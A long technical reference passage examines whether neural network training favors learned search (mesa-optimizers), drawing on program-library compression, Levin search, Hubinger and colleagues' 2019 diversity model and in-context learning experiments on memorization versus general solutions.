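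Shorter programs are also easier to find. Suppose there are 16 starting functions, all equally likely, so that each call takes 4 bits. A program of 32 calls then takes 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ programs of that length. Now suppose a library brings the number of functions to 32. Each call takes 5 bits, but a program of 5 calls takes only 25, and there are about 34 million such programs. A computer that tests a million programs per second would take 34 seconds to try all the 5-call programs and about 10²⁵ years to try all the 32-call ones. For sorting, Ellis and colleagues give figures of under 10 minutes of search with the library and more than 10⁷² years of brute force without it.

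DreamCoder still has to search. For each new task, it tests programs on the examples in order of their probability according to the neural network. Ellis and colleagues estimate the difficulty of this search as roughly breadth to the power of depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of likely functions at each step. A library reduces the depth but adds functions to choose from, and the neural network narrows the choice. On 108 text-editing problems, DreamCoder solved 3.7% within 10 minutes before learning and 79.6% afterwards.

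The researchers wrote DreamCoder's search procedure themselves, and the objective does not include its length. Once DreamCoder has found a program for a task, the program is fixed, and running it involves no search through programs. DreamCoder's search is thus closer to a base optimizer than to a mesa-optimizer. Similarly, training could find the combinations of components that a trained network merely stores.

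DreamCoder also gives a reason to doubt that a goal always takes fewer bits to store than the calls that combine shared components. Each of its list tasks was specified by 15 input-output examples. If each list had five numbers below 100, the examples for sorting would take about 1,000 bits written out in full, compared with 25 for the program in the simple calculation above. A definition of "sorted" would be much shorter than the examples, but not necessarily shorter than five calls to a good library.

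*Twitch* (Axelrod, Johansson and Smallbone, 2026) gives further evidence that a library speeds up search, up to a point. It looks for patterns that recur in the proofs of an automatic theorem prover. In one problem where the expression f(x, x) kept appearing, adding an axiom that gave it a short name cut the time to find a proof from about 250 seconds to about 10. But adding more than a few such axioms slowed the prover down, because it had more steps to consider. Axelrod and colleagues therefore used most of their patterns only to rank the existing steps. This let them use many more patterns, but on the same problem it only cut the time to about 130 seconds. With the patterns they found, the prover solved 12 problems with the highest difficulty rating.

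### Stitch and the value of a routine

Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2023), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, present Stitch, a much faster tool for finding shared routines. It took over only one of DreamCoder's jobs, compressing programs that already exist. Stitch scores a possible routine A for a set of programs P by the total saving:

U(A) = cost(P) − cost(P rewritten with A) − cost(A).

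This is roughly the size of the routine times the number of places that can use it, minus the cost of storing the routine once. Their small example has three programs that contain the expressions

3 + (2 + 4) × 2, 3 + 4 × (3 + x) and 3 + x × (2 + 1).

All three expressions have the form 3 + a × b, so Stitch defines f(a, b) = 3 + a × b. Each use of f replaces three symbols (3, + and ×) with one, which saves two. Three uses save six symbols, and the definition takes five, so the net saving is one symbol. With only two uses, f would have made the total longer.

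Larger routines with more uses save far more. Bowers and colleagues tested Stitch on eight sets of 250 programs that draw objects or build towers of blocks. Stitch learned at most 10 routines from 80% of each set, and these routines shortened the other 20% by a factor of between 2.55 and 11.57. At those rates, a castle program of average length would shrink from 189 symbols to about 74, and one that draws nuts and bolts from 76 to about 7.

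These factors directly measure how much a library reduces the number of bits needed for each further task. The fall from 1,000 bits to 200 in the worked example is a factor of 5, well within the range. But the people who made these programs deliberately gave them a lot of shared structure. Cao, Kunkel and colleagues (2022), in *BABBLE*, suspect that their makers even generated some of the programs from routines such as "scaled polygon", so a compressor would only have to recover those routines.

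Cao and colleagues used some of the same drawings to test a compressor that detects when two differently written expressions are equivalent. In their example, one polygon routine cuts three programs from 208 elements to 72, including the routine itself. They then removed some redundant steps that scaled a shape by a factor of 1. This shortened the original programs to 196 elements, but a compressor that matches only the written form found a worse routine and reached 81, while theirs still reached 72. How much a library saves therefore depends partly on how well the learner detects what tasks have in common.

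Cao and colleagues point out that a routine should be as specific as its uses allow, which bears on Wentworth's expectation that compactness leads to fewer and more general pieces. If a set of programs contains 2 + 1 and 3 + 1, the routine "add 1" is better than "add x and y" because it needs one argument per use instead of two. Wong and colleagues observe something similar in DreamCoder. If the polygons in its training tasks have sides of length 3, compression may favor a routine that draws only such polygons over one that also takes the length as an argument, although a programmer would prefer the second. Compression favors generality only as far as the tasks require it. The same reasoning suggests that compression favors a procedure that accepts any goal only if the goals vary enough to justify its extra length.

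The saving also depends on which tasks are counted. With 8 tasks in the worked example, the fixed library takes 4,600 bits and the searched library 4,900. A learner that compresses only those 8 tasks should not add search, while one that expects 92 more should. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, tested whether people compress only past tasks or also the ones they expect. Sixty participants built a series of geometric patterns and could save any intermediate shape for later use. In one of the two experiments, each group of four patterns shared a hidden part. Participants' choices of what to save fitted a model in which people compress the tasks they expect, and methods that compress only past tasks could not account for those choices. Gradient descent receives feedback only on tasks in its training data, so it seems closer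 to the methods that compress only past tasks, although varied training data may have a similar effect to compressing expected tasks.

### Libraries in ordinary code

Ordinary programs seem to have less in common than those drawings. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied DreamCoder's objective to Python solutions to programming-contest problems, using a language model to propose shared functions. They grouped similar solutions into collections of 30. The description length, including a library of about 10 functions, fell to 53% of the original. A typical function served about 5 programs, but 38% served only one. With 30 tasks, the fixed library in the worked example reduces the length to 30% of the original (9,000 bits instead of 30,000), so the example assumes a good deal more sharing than Kovačič and colleagues found.

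A system can also have a library and share almost nothing. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examines two systems in which language models build libraries for solving mathematics problems. The systems almost never reused a stored function, and their accuracy improved mainly because they corrected their own mistakes and compared several answers. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) examines one of these systems further and suggests that its lemmas were too specific to help with other problems.

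Reuse is more common in *SEAR* (2026), in which current language models write programs for robots and save skills for later tasks. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus reused 202 skills 660 times in total, while the other models reused between 26 and 126 skills. Even so, the final programs used only 16% to 21% of the available skill modules, and newer versions had replaced about a hundred skills in each library. These systems don't penalize length directly, so unused skills accumulate. Because the systems lack the pressure that the compression argument assumes, they are poor evidence about what a network under that pressure would learn.

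### Levin's universal search

A general procedure can be very short if running time does not matter. The limiting case is universal search, which Leonid Levin introduced in the 1970s. It works on any problem whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives each program p a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the computing time, where l(p) is the length of p in bits. A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time, and an 11-bit program gets half of that. Universal search checks each answer the programs produce and stops at the first correct one.

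*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the method in a few lines of pseudocode, which run each program up to a certain length for its share of a time limit, double the limit, and repeat. These lines stay the same however many tasks there are and however hard they are. Each task adds only a way to check its answers. In the formula for a general procedure, R is tiny and there is no separate model, apart from whatever the checks require. The pseudocode assumes a computer that can run any program. A description in a programming language doesn't have to include an interpreter for this, but a neural network would have to store one in its weights.

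Universal search can take a long time to run. If a program of length l bits solves the problem in T steps, universal search takes up to about 2^l × T steps. As *The New AI* notes, the factor 2^l may be huge but does not grow with the size of the problem, so in theory universal search is nearly as good as the best program for the job. In practice, the factor makes universal search too slow unless the program is short. Suppose a program runs for 1,000 steps on a computer that does a billion steps per second. Universal search finds the program in about half a minute if it is 25 bits long, but needs around 5 × 10⁴⁶ years if it is 200 bits long, like the wiring for one task in the worked example.

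A searched library that replaces 200 bits of wiring with a 50-bit goal has to make up the 150-bit difference by computation. The worked example allows 1,500 bits for the search routine, R. That is plenty for universal search, but a usable routine would have to rule out nearly all combinations of components without trying them, and the knowledge needed to do so also takes up bits. The estimate for R is therefore probably the most optimistic number in the example.

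Hutter describes a measure that takes running time into account by adding its logarithm to the length:

Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log₂ time(p) : program p outputs x }.

Each doubling of the running time now adds one bit to the score. A stored program that is 200 bits long and runs for T steps scores 200 + log₂ T. Universal search takes about 2²⁰⁰ × T steps to find that program, so its running time alone adds 200 + log₂ T bits to its score. Its own length adds more, so it saves nothing on a single task.

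With many tasks, the slow search can still get a better score. Storing the wiring adds 200 bits for every task, but if the score uses the time for one run, the slow search adds 200 bits only once. A logarithmic penalty is very lenient, since it treats 2²⁰⁰ steps as equivalent to 200 bits. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that penalizing time disfavors mesa-optimizers, which is more plausible for a harsher penalty, such as a fixed limit on the number of steps.

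Hutter credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first practical variants of universal search. Among other changes, these variants reuse subroutines from earlier, simpler problems. Each bit by which the subroutines shorten the program being searched for halves the search time.

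## Do diverse tasks still favor search when they have parts in common?

Hubinger and colleagues' second argument for search is a small mathematical model in which more varied environments make search more worthwhile. The model concerns how well limited training can cover many tasks, rather than policy length. But it also compares search with solutions that share no components, and its conclusion can reverse when tasks have even a little in common.

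### The model

The model measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Performing reliably well takes some minimum number of bits, which can come from the base optimizer during training or from the learned algorithm at run time.

Suppose training supplies P bits in total, an amount roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The environment consists of N instances, such as different mazes. The base optimizer spends f(x) bits on building a learned optimizer, which then adds x bits in whatever instance it faces. The other P − f(x) bits go into tuning the policy directly. Hubinger and colleagues assume that each instance requires "a completely distinct policy", so tuning for one instance does nothing for the others and the N instances have to divide it among them. Each instance then receives

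(P − f(x))/N + x.

The base optimizer chooses the x that makes this total largest. It cannot spend more than P, and the computing power available at run time limits x. Without search, each instance would receive P/N, so search is worthwhile if

x > f(x)/N.

As the number of instances N grows, f(x)/N shrinks toward zero, so any optimizer that training can produce eventually does better than no search. Suppose training supplies P = 10,000 bits and uses f(x) = 4,000 of them to build an optimizer that adds x = 50 bits on each instance (made-up numbers, since the paper gives none). With 1,000 instances, each receives 6 + 50 = 56 bits with search and 10 bits without it. Search breaks even at 80 instances. P cancels out of the comparison, so in this model longer training never makes search less attractive.

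Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the model with evolution. Plants follow simple policies because evolution had to spread its optimization over many different surroundings, while animals with nervous systems can do some of their own optimizing on the spot. But the example also shows that the assumption of distinct policies leaves out components that are useful in many surroundings. Photosynthesis, for instance, is intricately tuned and works almost anywhere with light and water.

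### Objections from readers

A commenter on the forum version of Hubinger and colleagues' paper questioned this assumption, citing pre-training, in which developers train a model on broad data before adapting it to particular tasks. More pre-training becomes worthwhile as the number of tasks grows, which seems to be the opposite of what the paper's model predicts. The commenter tentatively suggested that this is because the tasks don't need completely distinct policies. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, did well on many tasks with the single policy of predicting the next word.

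Another objection was to the model's assumption that f(x) is independent of N. A footnote originally justified this by saying that optimization "looks the same regardless of what environment it is applied to". A commenter called this "blatantly false" unless the only optimizers are idealized agents like AIXI, which considers every computable model of its world. A practical optimizer needs knowledge of its domain, or it will repeat work that training has already done. For example, finding the longest path through a graph is very hard in general but easy if the graph has no loops, and an optimizer must know there are no loops to take advantage of that. Hubinger and colleagues softened the footnote to say that f(x) is only "relatively independent" of the environment. They expected environments to differ mainly in how much optimization they need, and the commenter expected the reverse.

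In the example above, if the learned optimizer needed just 7 bits of special knowledge for each of the 1,000 instances, f(x) would rise from 4,000 to 11,000 bits, more than training can supply. The model therefore works only if search needs little extra information for each new instance, which is plausible only if the instances share the knowledge that search relies on. It is awkward to assume this shared knowledge for search while assuming that direct tuning shares nothing across instances.

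Another reply was that search generalizes well only if the system can work out its options, their consequences and how good those consequences are. AlphaZero had the rules of its games built in, so its search could predict the result of every move. The same commenter thought that a large enough collection of heuristics could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. Someone else offered a game as a counterexample. On each turn, the player adds A or B to a string, and a hash function scrambles the result into a new string. The player wins if the string starts with a 1 in binary after ten turns. Similar strings have unrelated hashes, so experience with one string doesn't help with another. A player who chooses blindly wins half the time, while one who computes the hashes for both options on the last turn wins three times out of four. The first commenter agreed that heuristics fail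 here but did not consider the game realistic. The game comes close to the 2019 assumption, since its instances share almost nothing except the rule for computing hashes.

### Allowing some sharing

The following extension is this reference's own, and the 2019 paper contains nothing like it. Suppose a fraction s of the tuning helps in every instance, and only the rest has to be divided among them. Each instance then receives

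(P − f(x))(s + (1 − s)/N) + x.

Setting s = 0 gives the original model. Without search, each instance receives P(s + (1 − s)/N), so search wins only if

x > f(x)(s + (1 − s)/N).

As N grows, the right-hand side now approaches s·f(x) instead of zero. The training that goes into a learned optimizer would otherwise have improved the shared parts, and losing that improvement affects every instance, however many there are.

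With the same numbers as before, search is still better at N = 1,000 if s = 0, but at s = 0.05 each instance receives about 356 bits with search and 510 without it. The table gives the bits per instance, first without search and then with it.

| Instances | s = 0 | s = 0.01 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 / 650 | 1,090 / 704 | 1,450 / 920 |
| 100 | 100 / 110 | 199 / 169 | 595 / 407 |
| 1,000 | 10 / 56 | 110 / 116 | 510 / 356 |
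| 1,000,000 | 0.01 / 50 | 100 / 110 | 500 / 350 |

In this example, each bit of search requires 80 bits of training. In the original model, the base optimizer should use up to N bits of training to gain one bit of search, so a diverse enough environment justifies any amount of training per bit. With sharing, the most it should use is 1/s, which is 20 bits if s = 0.05. Once more than 1.25% of the tuning is shared, no number of instances makes this mesa-optimizer worthwhile.

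The most important omission from the extension is unseen tasks that need new combinations of familiar parts. The formula treats all bits as interchangeable, so 500 bits of shared tuning always beat 50 bits of search. But a system with good components still has to choose how to combine them. If a new task needs 20 bits' worth of choices about which components to use, and no stored rule makes those choices, search might help but better components will not. Training rewards success on such tasks only if they come up in training. They may come up often, since a model that sees each example only once is always working on something at least slightly new.

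The extension also assumes that s stays the same however much tuning there is, but shared tuning probably runs out. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that, in its simplified setting, training learns the structure common to all tasks first and then learns the distinct parts much faster. Suppose only the first 500 bits of tuning can help everywhere and all later tuning is specific to one instance. With 1,000 instances, each receives 509.5 bits without search, almost exactly as in the table. But the 4,000 bits for search now come entirely from the instance-specific tuning, so with search each instance receives 500 + 5.5 + 50 = 555.5 bits, more than without it. The result therefore depends on whether any shared structure is left to learn when training could start to build a search procedure.

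Shared components can also make search more efficient, as DreamCoder's library did. At s = 0.05 and N = 1,000, search would be favored if the components cut its description length from 4,000 bits to below about 980. The extension therefore shows that diversity alone is not enough to favor search, but it doesn't show that heuristics are favored.

### Memorized and general solutions in small transformers

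Nobody has measured P, f(x) or s in a real network, but researchers have trained small transformers on varying numbers of tasks and observed when they stop relying on stored solutions. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this experiment. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The transformer received up to 16 examples of inputs x and answers y = w·x plus noise, and had to predict the answer for each new input. Each training set contained a fixed number of different tasks.

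Two solutions are possible. The memorizing solution stores every training task, checks how well each one fits the examples, and averages them with weights

pᵢ ∝ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²),

where Eᵢ is the sum of task i's squared errors and σ² is the variance of the noise. The general solution, ridge regression, ignores the training tasks and computes an estimate directly from the examples:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

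X contains the example inputs, y contains their answers, and I is the identity matrix. In the simplest case, a task is just a slope. Suppose the training tasks have slopes 1 and 3, σ² is 0.25, and a new task with slope 2.5 gives the examples (1, 2.5) and (2, 5). The memorizing solution puts nearly all its weight on 3, the closer of the two training slopes. Ridge regression gives a slope of 12.5/5.25, or about 2.4.

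With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers trained by Raventós and colleagues behaved like the memorizing solution and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks they moved toward ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given them a lower training error. More training data per task brought the network closer to memorizing below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer to ridge regression above it. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, while extra layers or wider vectors raised it. These results roughly fit the compression argument, since memorizing takes more storage for every added task and ridge regression does not.

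Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this trade-off into a formula. After an amount of training t, they set the log-odds of the memorizing solution over the general one to

γ·t^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK.

ΔL is how much lower the memorizing solution's training loss is, and ΔK reflects how much more complex it is. They estimated each solution's complexity by running standard compression software on its code and data, then raised the results to a power β to account for how hard it is for a transformer to implement complex solutions. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favors the general solution. The memorizing solution's advantage in loss accumulates with more training and can eventually outweigh the complexity term.

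After fitting only α, β and γ, Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the transformers' outputs very closely in regression, classification, and guessing the contents of urns from the balls drawn so far. In regression, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation on average. This is good evidence that a preference for short descriptions affects what small transformers learn. But they had to estimate the strength of that preference from the fit, and it fell as the networks' MLP blocks got wider, so larger models memorized more.

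*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) also explains the switch as a tradeoff between loss and complexity, and measures complexity from the trained network itself. At intermediate numbers of tasks, the transformers first behaved like ridge regression and then specialized in the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift toward memorizing even with many tasks, although Raventós and colleagues had reported that more training in that case only brought the network closer to ridge regression.

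### Why the general solution comes first

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived the order in which a network learns two ways of predicting the next word in a simple model of text. Each document has one topic from a fixed set, and each topic is a set of word frequencies. The network can identify the topic from those it has stored, or it can count the words in the document so far and add one to each count. With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words, the stored topics have 512 × 31 = 15,872 free parameters. The counting rule requires estimating a map with 32² = 1,024 parameters, however many topics there are. It therefore needs less data and appears first, but the network switches to the stored topics once it has trained on more words than they have parameters. One-layer transformers followed both predictions closely.

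As in the 2019 model, the specialized solution becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows, while the general solution does not. But more training eventually reverses the outcome, which cannot happen in the 2019 model. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the switch is inevitable as the data grow, unless something limits the network or its training.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence of such a limit. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The network memorized the chains directly when there were fewer than about 94, but with more it learned a general solution first and memorized them later. They estimated from how long this later switch to memorization took that it would never happen above about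 7,000 chains, probably because the network could not store and retrieve that many. This kind of capacity limit is one of the forms of simplicity bias that Hubinger and colleagues listed.

The lower threshold has a different cause, a race between a general circuit and a memorizing one. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorizing by labeling each sequence with the chain it came from, the threshold rose about tenfold. So whether a network learned the general solution at all depended on how quickly each circuit formed, as well as on how complex the finished solutions were.

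The number of tasks may not be the right measure of diversity either. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that a sharp transition still occurs as task diversity grows when the training tasks come from a structured distribution. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) found that a few well-chosen tasks can be enough for a network to learn to solve new ones. They trained a network that can adjust only how it combines fixed random features, using four regression tasks in three dimensions that averaged to zero and varied equally in every direction. The network began to solve new tasks after about a million training samples and had still not memorized the four training tasks after a billion.

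Turnbull and Simon explain this by showing that the general solution is roughly a simplified version of the memorizing one. The general solution uses only the average of the training tasks and how they vary around it, while memorizing requires finer statistical detail. They then trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks that differed mainly in one such detail, the kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are. Transformers trained on ordinary random tasks began to memorize them, but those trained on tasks with the kurtosis removed kept solving new tasks throughout training. The number of tasks was the same in both cases, so N in the 2019 model cannot be the whole explanation.

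### Is the general solution a search?

In these experiments the general solution is usually a formula. Ridge regression has one, as does the closely related method of least squares. The version in Turnbull and Simon's theory is even simpler when the tasks average to zero. It multiplies each example's answer by the similarity between that example's input and the new input, adds the results and rescales the sum. In the networks of Gibson and colleagues, the general solution is a form of induction head that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. None of these methods compares possible answers against a goal. But a transformer could reach the same outputs by gradient descent, as it could with least squares.

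Although the memorizing solution looks more like search, because its formula scores every stored task by how well it fits the examples, Gibson and colleagues found that its circuit works differently. The circuit averages information from the whole sequence into one vector that identifies the chain, and later parts of the network use this vector to retrieve the stored probabilities. When they replaced the vector with one from another chain's sequence, the network made predictions for that other chain, so it was selecting a stored specialist rather than working out a new solution.

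Commenters in the forum discussion had already raised this difficulty. One wrote that people, and systems that have learned how to learn, do reasonably well without search, at least in a strict sense of the word. Another disagreed, after watching a child solve logic puzzles by trial and error until she could recognize the solutions at once. The 2019 model can't be used to settle the disagreement, because x measures how far the learned algorithm narrows down the possibilities at run time, and a formula can do that as well as a search can. The model is better read as an argument for computation that adapts to each instance. The regression experiments support that reading. They also show how far real tasks can be from the assumption of distinct policies, because one short procedure solves every regression task even though each has a different answer.

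## Does training reward short descriptions, and can a transformer store a loop cheaply?

Training seems to favor simple behavior, but a network's design affects what counts as simple. In an ordinary transformer, many tasks can use the same copy of a component, but a step that has to run ten times in a row needs ten copies. Search usually repeats its steps, so it loses much of the length advantage that the compression argument relies on. Networks that can run the same weights again, including language models that write out their reasoning, largely avoid this problem.

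### Vendrov's objection

Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* begins by contrasting programmers with gradient descent. Programmers like short code because it is easy to write and check, and they often accept a slower program to get it. He argues that, with no limit on computation, the shortest program for a problem is usually some kind of search. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but a list of 20 different items has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders.

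Gradient descent looks for the weights that give the best approximate solution within fixed limits on computation and memory. Vendrov's rough figures for a network of 2022 were 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Every candidate that the network evaluates uses computation and memory that could have gone into a better direct policy. Kolmogorov complexity does not account for this use, and Vendrov doubts that gradient descent rewards short descriptions enough to make up for it, if it rewards them at all. *Searching for Search* adds that a transformer cannot run some algorithms at all, because there is a hard limit on how many sequential steps it can take before it makes a prediction.

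He limits the objection to search, so a network might still represent a goal and steer toward it as a thermostat does. He also expects search in environments with few regularities to exploit, such as mazes that change at random, because heuristics would have little advantage there. He thinks evolution differs from gradient descent because a genome is too small to specify a brain in detail, which gives evolution a reason to favor short descriptions, while neural networks have weights to spare. One commenter thought he overstated the importance of the limit on genome size, and doubted that people could have been so successful with an algorithm that doesn't search.

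The objection therefore has two parts. The first is that search takes too much compute to run, and whether that is true depends on the task and the compute available. The second is that training doesn't select for short descriptions, and newer research is mainly relevant to this part.

### Small weights and short programs

In the forum discussions, Vendrov argued that large networks generalize because training finds weights with a small norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), not because it finds short programs. Weight decay directly reduces this norm, and several other features of training have a similar effect.

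Description length and weight norm can give different results. A programmer can describe a network of ten identical layers by writing out one layer and adding "repeat ten times", so the description is hardly longer than for a single layer. But a penalty on the norm counts each copy separately, and the sum of the squared weights is ten times as large as for one layer.

Two recent theorems suggest that this difference depends on the type of network. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) studies residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a running vector, as in a transformer. It defines a measure of weight size that counts a weight more heavily the more it affects the output. A small boolean circuit can approximate a network with a low value on this measure, and a small circuit can be converted into a network with a low value. The match is loose, so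 if the smallest circuit for a task has 1,000 gates, minimizing the measure guarantees only a circuit of about a million gates.

Jacot notes that looking for the smallest circuit works about as well as looking for the shortest program, except when a solution's running time is much larger than its description length, as with a short loop that runs many times. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest circuit for a task can't be a mesa-optimizer. If they are right, a preference for small weights in an ordinary network might even make search less likely. But Jacot's measure differs from the norm that weight decay reduces, and the theorem does not establish that gradient descent finds the minimum.

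The other theorem concerns looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that for a looped transformer with weights of fixed precision, the smallest possible norm tracks program length. If N(f) is the smallest sum of squared weights that computes a function f, in units of the smallest nonzero squared weight, then

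N(f) ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The logarithm appears because a nonzero weight carries information in its position as well as its value. In a network with more possible positions, each position carries more bits. A function whose shortest program has a million bits would need a sum of roughly 50,000 units if the formula were exact at that size.

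Vendrov's distinction between small norm and short description therefore mostly disappears in looped networks, at least for the best possible network. Musat's theorem does not cover the networks that training produces, nor does it support the idea that drawing weights at random produces simple programs. Musat found that among very wide looped networks with independent random weights, either almost none have a small norm or almost none ever produce an output.

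### How much room simple behaviors take up

The main reply to Vendrov in 2022 was that training finds simple behaviors more easily because they fill more of parameter space, an argument from volume that Wentworth had also used. The alignment researcher Lucius Bushnaq explains a version of it using ordinary programs in *From SLT to AIT*, a 2025 post. Suppose every string of 20 bits is a program, and the computer ignores whatever follows the program's end. If a behavior needs 5 bits, the other 15 can be anything, so 32,768 strings produce it. Only 1,024 strings produce a behavior that needs 10 bits. A randomly chosen string is therefore 32 times as likely to produce the first behavior as the second, even though nothing penalizes length.

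The corresponding description length in a neural network is

log₂(V / V_ε),

where V is the volume of all the allowed weight settings and V_ε is the volume of those whose outputs match the behavior to within a tolerance ε. If one setting in a thousand will do, the behavior costs about 10 bits.

How closely this measure agrees with program length is an open question. Bushnaq doubts that the two agree for every architecture, since many architectures can't imitate a general-purpose computer even for a limited time. Recurrent networks, which feed their results back into the same weights, and transformers that write out their reasoning both can. But Bushnaq found the proof for such transformers harder than expected. The earlier post *Proof idea* sketches the claim for recurrent networks and compares their learning to a preference over programs with limits on length, running time and memory. On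 that account, Vendrov's point about computation would still hold, because a short search that takes too long would be excluded.

Vendrov had two objections to the volume argument. In a network that is just one square matrix of weights, there is generally no description of the behavior shorter than the matrix itself, so he thought the argument must rely on some further assumption. He also thought that if simple behaviors left most weights free, developers should be able to shrink GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, by a factor of 10 to 100, but he wrote that in practice they managed about a factor of 2 before performance fell sharply. One reply was that a region with half its directions free is already enormous. Another was that a free direction may involve many weights at once, so it doesn't always correspond to a weight that someone could delete.

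Bushnaq gave a mathematical reason to connect volume with simplicity. Near a setting of the weights that fits the data perfectly, the training loss is shaped roughly like a bowl, steep in some directions and flat in others. The number of flat directions depends on how many independent features the network computes. For example, if a network computes a·x + b·x, raising a and lowering b by the same amount doesn't change its output, so a whole line of settings fits equally well. A network that computes a·x + b·x² has no such line, because x and x² are independent features. Networks with fewer and smaller independent features therefore sit in broader bowls. The calculation assumes a perfect fit and holds only near it.

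This reasoning favors sharing, since two tasks need fewer independent features when they share one than when each has its own. It doesn't favor a planner over specialists that share their parts. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, another forum post from 2022, also traced flat regions to networks that discard information distinguishing one training input from another, and left open how those regions relate to Kolmogorov complexity. Interest in the breadth of these regions later faded, according to *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*.

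Recent measurements of volume itself broadly support the link to simplicity. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) studied the Pythia family of open language models, in sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. To measure complexity, they estimated how fast the volume of equally good settings shrinks as the tolerance tightens. They also compressed the models, for instance by storing the weights less precisely, until the loss rose past a threshold. Models that scored as more complex were harder to compress, and the relationship was close to linear for much of training. In their theory, redundant directions matter more for compressibility than how steep the other directions are.

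Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated volumes directly. They put the chance that random starting weights would behave like the trained 31-million-parameter Pythia model at about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. That corresponds to a description of about 1.2 billion bits, though their method tends to underestimate volume and so overestimate length. Networks that had overfitted their training data occupied smaller volumes than networks that generalized well, as the volume argument predicts. Scherlis and Belrose still think the strictest form of that argument, in which training picks each solution exactly in proportion to its volume and fit, is probably false for real networks.

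A preference for short descriptions also has to compete with accuracy. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as minimizing the combined length of a model and the data encoded with it. They predict that a network will move from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature only when it has enough data that better predictions shorten the encoded data by more than the feature lengthens the model. The networks in their partly synthetic benchmark followed the same path as an ideal compressor.

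This matters for large language models because they train on so much text. In the worked example with 100 tasks, the general procedure was 10,000 bits shorter than the fixed library. If training weighed bits in the way Kasetty and colleagues describe, the library would cancel that difference over a trillion tokens by predicting just one hundred-millionth of a bit better per token. So even if training does favor short policies, that preference might not decide between two policies that differ even slightly in how well they predict.

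The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that learning can't work without some prior preference among explanations. If a function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, most people expect it to map 0 to 0, but for any other answer, some formula fits the same three points. Ebtekar and colleagues favor short programs and see preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly do too. They add that any preference can count as a preference for simplicity in a suitable language, so they measure length relative to what a learner already has available. For example, "Text of *Hamlet*" is a complete description only for someone who knows the play or where to find it.

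The lengths of the shortest descriptions of the same thing in two programming languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them. This bound doesn't apply to a single forward pass of a transformer, because it can't imitate an arbitrary program. A forward pass can describe many things compactly, but it can't describe a loop that way.

### Reuse across tasks and across steps

Suppose ten tasks each use the same 1,000-bit routine once. A transformer can store it in one layer for all of them, as it does with an induction head, so the routine takes 1,000 bits instead of 10,000.

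Suppose a single task has to run the routine ten times, with each run using the result of the last. A program can store the routine once and add a loop, which takes little more than 1,000 bits. In an ordinary transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and the layers do not share weights. Each run has to happen in a later layer than the one before it and needs its own copy of the routine, so ten runs take 10,000 bits. If ten tasks each needed ten runs, the transformer would still need only ten copies, compared with a hundred for separate specialists and one for a program with a loop.

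The worked example changes considerably when search has to repeat its steps. Suppose search takes ten rounds in sequence, each using the 1,500-bit search routine and the model of the environment. The table gives the total length in bits for 100 tasks.

| Design | Program with loops | Single forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed library, each component in one place | 23,000 | 23,000 |
| Fixed library, each component in ten places | 23,000 | 50,000 |
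| Searched library | 9,500 | 50,000 |
| General procedure | 13,000 | 85,000 |

The general procedure was much shorter than the fixed library, but now it is longer. If the library needs each component in only one place, the general procedure becomes shorter at 514 tasks instead of 34. Some libraries will need copies too, because one task may use a component early and another may use it late. Even if every component needs ten copies, the general procedure becomes shorter only at 334 tasks.

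These figures apply only when each round must wait for the previous one. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in its input, so it can carry out one operation in many places at once without storing extra copies of it. For example, it could test one candidate at each of a hundred positions and compare the results in a later layer. Broad, shallow search therefore needs much less storage than deep search, in which each result determines what to try next.

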